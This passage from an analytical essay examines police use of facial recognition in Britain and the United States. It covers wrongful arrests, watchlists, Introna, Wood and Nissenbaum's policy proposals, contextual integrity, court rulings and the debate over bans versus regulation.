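Police in Jacksonville, Florida, neglected that independent evidence. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, attributes the wrongful arrests there to officers who treated the software's candidates as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest in the United States, rather than as leads to investigate. This fits Introna and Wood's prediction about deference better than Fresno does, and no raised threshold is needed to explain it. In Britain, the New Statesman (2026) counts the arrest of Alvi Choudhury, 26, at his home in Southampton among a growing number of cases that cast doubt on the technology's reliability. Such cases come to light one at a time, so we cannot tell from them how often a match leads to a wrongful arrest.

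Police can discover a mistake sooner in live use than in retrospective use. An officer in the street can ask the person in front of him for a name and a document. After a retrospective search, the police may not meet the suspect until they arrest him. Supervision of retrospective searches also seems to be weaker. Muncaster (2026), in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*, reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, audited five forces and found that compliance was uneven, and better for live than for retrospective use.

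### Which part of the system does the harm

In Jacksonville the software supplied the wrong names, but the arrests happened because officers did not investigate further. A more accurate algorithm would have made such arrests rarer, but proper investigation could have prevented them even with the same algorithm. The arrests were therefore mostly a failure of human checking.

For the eight Black Londoners whom the cameras wrongly flagged, the human check limited the harm to a short conversation at worst, but the unequal risk arose earlier, from some mixture of algorithm, watchlist and location. At least one force, Essex Police, paused live facial recognition after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

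The system can correctly identify people whom nobody wants to arrest, and whether it flags them depends on who is on the watchlist. Computer Weekly reports that senior officers from the Met and South Wales Police told a House of Lords committee in December 2023 that they chose pictures by the category of crime attached to them, without assessing the threat each person posed in that setting. Even perfect matching would not help someone who should not have been on the list. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, restates the view of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, that the technology is too dangerous in police hands even if it is fully accurate.

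Official scrutiny of facial recognition can miss either the software or how police use it. The ICO (2025) found a high level of assurance at South Wales Police and Gwent Police, but it audited their governance and data handling and did not test the software. The National Physical Laboratory tested software but did not follow officers on an investigation. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, has watched recent live deployments and noticed differences in practice between forces, so even a thorough study of one force would not show how the others behave.

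## The 2009 policy report with Helen Nissenbaum and its recommendations

Introna and Wood close their 2004 paper with four proposals. Two are for research. They wanted closer study of the algorithms, to find out why biases arise and how to limit them, and of real installations, to learn how the technology should fit into a wider security system. The other two are for legal frameworks. One would protect against misuse, and they thought it more urgent as private installations increased. The other would be a "very strong" framework to prohibit or control the circulation of people's face prints, or templates, without due process. They connect misuse with what Gary Marx calls surveillance creep, the tendency of a system installed for one purpose to be used for others.

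Each proposal is only a sentence or two long, and the hardest questions remain open. "Due process" could mean that police need a judge's warrant before they search driving licence photographs, or only that drivers receive notice and can complain afterwards. Introna and Wood also do not choose between prohibiting the circulation of face prints and controlling it, and critics of the technology still disagree about which is right.

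### Sorting the tasks

Introna returned to policy with Helen Nissenbaum in *Facial Recognition Technology A Survey of Policy and Implementation Issues* (2010), which New York University had issued in April 2009 and Lancaster then listed as a working paper. According to the abstract, they aimed to bridge the divide between purely technical and purely socio-political analysis. They distinguish tasks for which the technology seems ready, tasks with obstacles that better technology or sound operating procedures may overcome, and issues that appear intractable. They also treat efficacy as an ethical matter, which is sensible because a system that rarely finds anyone still exposes every passer-by to the risk of being stopped by mistake.

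The sorting implies that a buyer should ask what a system is for before asking how accurate it is. A good result at a passport gate, where people stand still and face the camera, does not justify buying the same software for a railway station.

Jennifer Lynch, an attorney for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, quoted some of the findings in her testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *What Facial Recognition Technology Means for Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2012). She cites Introna and Nissenbaum as finding that the technology "performs rather poorly" with people who do not voluntarily identify themselves, particularly in picking out a "face in the crowd". The Foundation was campaigning for legal limits on the technology, and the passages she quoted supported its case.

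By her account, Introna and Nissenbaum thought it unlikely that accurate recognition of this kind would become an "operational reality for the foreseeable future". They reasoned that nobody can control how a face in a crowd appears to the camera, and that faces vary too little across a large population. Engineers can work on the first problem with better cameras and software, but the second looks more like a permanent fact about people, which would put crowds among the intractable cases.

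### The forecast about crowds

Introna and Wood had expressed a similar view in 2004, when they wrote that facial recognition might only ever be of limited use on its own. Others agreed at the time. Fretty (2011), in *Face-Recognition Surveillance*, reports estimates that the technology had a failure rate of 38.6 per cent in a 2003 trial at Boston's Logan airport and that algorithms identified anonymous pedestrians only 60 per cent of the time. He also quotes Stephen Graham, who had written about digital surveillance with Wood, as saying that the technology works only when people "stand in line in decent lighting conditions".

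But Fretty cites an experiment in which researchers lengthened a video clip from one second to eight, and accuracy rose from 83 to 96 per cent for one algorithm and from 65 to 99 per cent for another. Recognising moving people was evidently difficult partly because the software had too little footage of each face, which cheaper computing could fix.

In 2011 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University identified 31 per cent of students on a campus by comparing their faces with Facebook profile photographs, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Automated Facial Recognition* (2013). That rate would have been low for police use, but the researchers had used no special database. They concluded that accuracy and computing costs still ruled out recognising everyone everywhere, but they expected both limits to fade, which proved the better forecast.

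Systems continued to fail in the field for some years. *About Face* (2021) recounts that New York's transit authority abandoned a trial in which the system failed to identify anyone properly. But the London cameras now lead to hundreds of arrests a year with very few false alerts, which is an operational reality by any ordinary standard. Introna and Nissenbaum's forecast held for about a decade and then failed. The cameras search only for people on a chosen list. This is easier than naming everyone in the street, but it is what police wanted the technology to do.

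Introna and Nissenbaum's point about variation still holds, but more narrowly. Grother's comparison of Polish and Ghanaian men showed that the lack of variation is now mostly a problem within groups, and that it is worse in some groups than in others.

Lynch also paraphrases the 2009 report as suggesting that false positives in large databases could shift the burden of identification onto certain ethnic groups. She adds that this could weaken the presumption of innocence, because a defendant would have to show that he is not the person the system named. Software that returns a list of candidates instead of a single name does not help much. If a search for one robber produces twenty faces, at least nineteen belong to people who did not commit the robbery, and police may question any of them.

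She quotes Peter Schaar, then Germany's data protection commissioner, from the same report. He said that false positives "render innocent people suspects for a time" and leave them needing to justify themselves. His concern has held up better than the forecast. The wrongful arrests in Jacksonville followed the pattern he described, although no camera was scanning a crowd.

### Faces outside their setting

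In 2004, Introna and Wood also raised a worry that does not depend on errors. They wrote that people accept giving up a photograph for a licence or a library card as long as they control its use and circulation. Usually an official compares the picture with the face and forgets it. Introna and Wood asked what happens once faces start to circulate in an invisible network, even for mundane reasons.

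Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why this might be wrong. It holds that information should flow by the norms of the setting it came from, such as health care, education or civic life. Her paper *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* describes a flow by its sender, its recipient, its subject, the type of information and the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information passes. When a woman applies for a driving licence, she is both subject and sender, the licensing office is the recipient, and the information is a photograph attached to her name. The transmission principle is that she must supply the photograph to drive. If the office later lets detectives search the photographs, the recipient and the terms have changed, although the picture is the same and her face was never a secret.

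Introna and Wood had complained that familiar notions of privacy fit automated systems badly. Contextual integrity works rather well for these systems because it can apply even when the information is not secret and no human sees it.

The theory as described here comes from Nissenbaum's separate work, but a passage quoted in Norval and Prasopoulou's *Public faces* links it to the 2009 report. In that passage, she and Introna write that facial recognition disrupts normal flows of information "by connecting facial images with identity" and then with whatever else a database holds. In 2014, Nissenbaum and Solon Barocas made the point about computing generally, writing that it allows practices that "frequently diverge from entrenched informational norms".

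Norval and Prasopoulou apply the theory to Facebook, which in 2010 began suggesting names for people in users' photographs. Users had uploaded and tagged pictures to share them with friends. Facebook turned the tags into face templates, a new type of information whose terms of use users had not agreed to, and a person's friends could now supply data about her without asking. Facebook replied that users could choose who saw their photographs and could switch the suggestions off. Norval and Prasopoulou also find the theory useful for detecting breaches of settled norms but less useful when a technology enters a setting whose norms are still forming, as those of social media were.

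Driving licences are an easier case. After a hockey riot in Vancouver in June 2011, the public insurer that issues licences in British Columbia offered to compare pictures of rioters with its licence photographs. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reports that the provincial commissioner refused to allow it. The insurer could search its photographs for licence fraud, but it had not told its customers that it would also use them to catch rioters. This objection would apply even if every match were correct. In the United States, by contrast, Lynch told the senators that the FBI had already worked with North Carolina to search the state's licence records for criminals.

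The objection is not always decisive, and Nissenbaum does not intend it to be, since her theory is also meant to give grounds for accepting some disruptions. For example, most people would probably accept a search of licence photographs to help find a kidnapped child.

A different criticism is that the theory permits too much. In *To be a face in the crowd*, Kaplan (2023) argues that collecting face data is already a risk, so it is not enough for police to keep the data within its legitimate setting. Thousands of trivial sightings of one person, each tied to her name, are easy to combine into a psychological profile that an employer or a political campaign could exploit. He thinks an authority can justly impose such a risk only if its purpose justifies the risk, no less risky method would achieve that purpose, and the benefit is proportionate to the risk.

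Kaplan's argument works well against a network that records everyone's movements, but less well against a camera that compares each face with a watchlist and immediately deletes those that do not match. He tries to address this weakness by arguing that accuracy depends on the number and diversity of faces in the database, so police cannot simply enter the one face they want. Here he seems to confuse the images used to train an algorithm with the gallery it searches, since an algorithm trained elsewhere on millions of faces can look for a single person.

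### What became of the four proposals

The research that Introna and Wood asked for has advanced furthest. NIST measures errors by demographic group, and British police publish counts of their live deployments, though independent studies of how officers behave are still scarce.

A 2022 Virginia statute required facial recognition algorithms that local police use to achieve at least 98 per cent true positives in NIST's tests, with minimal variation in performance between groups. The 98 per cent minimum limits only missed matches, so an algorithm could meet it and still produce too many false matches.

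In Britain, Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, sued South Wales Police over its live facial recognition cameras, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour. The judges found that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. They also held that the force had failed in its equality duty because it had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential for commercial reasons, but the judges did not accept this as an excuse. The ruling makes the buyer responsible for finding out how the software treats different groups, though it does not open the proprietary code that Introna and Wood complained of to inspection.

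The third proposal, a legal framework against misuse, has made less progress. British police have relied on their common law powers and on general law about data protection, equality and human rights. The Home Office consulted on police use and in 2026 announced stronger laws. For the United States, Kugler (2023), in *Public Perceptions Can Guide Regulation of Public Facial Recognition*, describes government use as largely unregulated, and *Beyond surveillance*, from 2024, calls US regulation as a whole a patchwork of laws without comprehensive oversight. In 2019, San Francisco barred its own departments, including the police, from using the technology. Introna and Wood had private companies' use particularly in mind, and *About Face* mentions a 2019 US bill, which Congress did not pass, that would have required some companies to obtain people's consent before identifying or tracking them.

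The law on circulating face prints is stricter for companies than for the state. Illinois has required private firms since 2008 to obtain written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face, and individuals can sue, but the statute exempts government agencies. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans building face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or CCTV. Public bodies share photographs with each other more freely. Lynch reported in 2012 that the FBI and the US departments of defence and homeland security could already exchange biometric data easily, and that exemptions for law enforcement made the federal Privacy Act unlikely to offer meaningful protection. In Britain, where about 86 per cent of the population holds a passport, the policing minister announced in 2023 that he intended to open passport photographs to police searches. Introna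 and Wood wanted a very strong law to control this kind of circulation.

### Bans or rules

People who want a ban argue mainly that the technology does harm even when it is accurate. Cameras that recognise faces can record everyone who attends a protest, a mosque or an abortion clinic. Kaplan reports suspicions that the Chinese authorities used such a system to find and arrest dozens of dissidents, petitioners and journalists before the 2016 G20 summit in Hangzhou. New America's *Civil Rights Concerns Regarding Law Enforcement Use of Face Recognition Technology* adds that police access to licence photographs and other databases may already cover more than 133 million Americans, and that Black and brown people and immigrants are especially at risk. *The ethics of inattention* notes that some critics even compare the technology to nuclear waste. A ban also has a practical advantage, because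 outsiders can more easily check whether a police force owns a system than whether each name on its watchlist deserves to be there.

Supporters of regulated use say a ban would end uses such as arresting violent offenders and searching for missing children. In some cases, the people affected have also consented. In Ontario, gamblers who want to stop can ask casinos to keep them out, and the casinos use cameras to compare arriving customers with a list of those who asked. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada notes that the system discards the images of everyone else. A general ban would end this scheme along with the surveillance of protests.

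It is difficult to write rules that separate the two. *Facial Recognition Technologies in the Wild* proposes a US federal office that would regulate systems by their intended use and level of risk, an approach similar to the 2009 report's sorting of tasks. The Canadian commissioner's office suggests asking whether a measure is necessary for a specific need, likely to be effective, and proportionate in its effect on privacy, and whether a less invasive alternative exists. The British railway trial led to no arrests, so it would be hard to show that it was effective. The Croydon cameras would pass the effectiveness test, but it would be harder to show that they are proportionate.

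In *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, separate concerns about poor performance from other concerns and hold that they merit different policy responses. They also warn that the technology can substantially affect privacy and civil liberties even when its use breaks no current law. In 2009, critics of crowd surveillance could base their case on poor performance, as Introna and Nissenbaum partly did, but critics now have to argue about its purpose. A ban on those grounds needs to specify which purposes it prohibits.

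The EU has tried to do this for live police cameras. Under the AI Act, police may not use real-time facial recognition in public places except to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A member state must first pass a law permitting this, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each case in advance. The rules for searching recorded footage are looser. The exceptions would cover many of the Met's most serious suspects. They seem unlikely to cover the registered sex offenders whom police stopped at the Notting Hill Carnival, since most of them were not suspected of anything.
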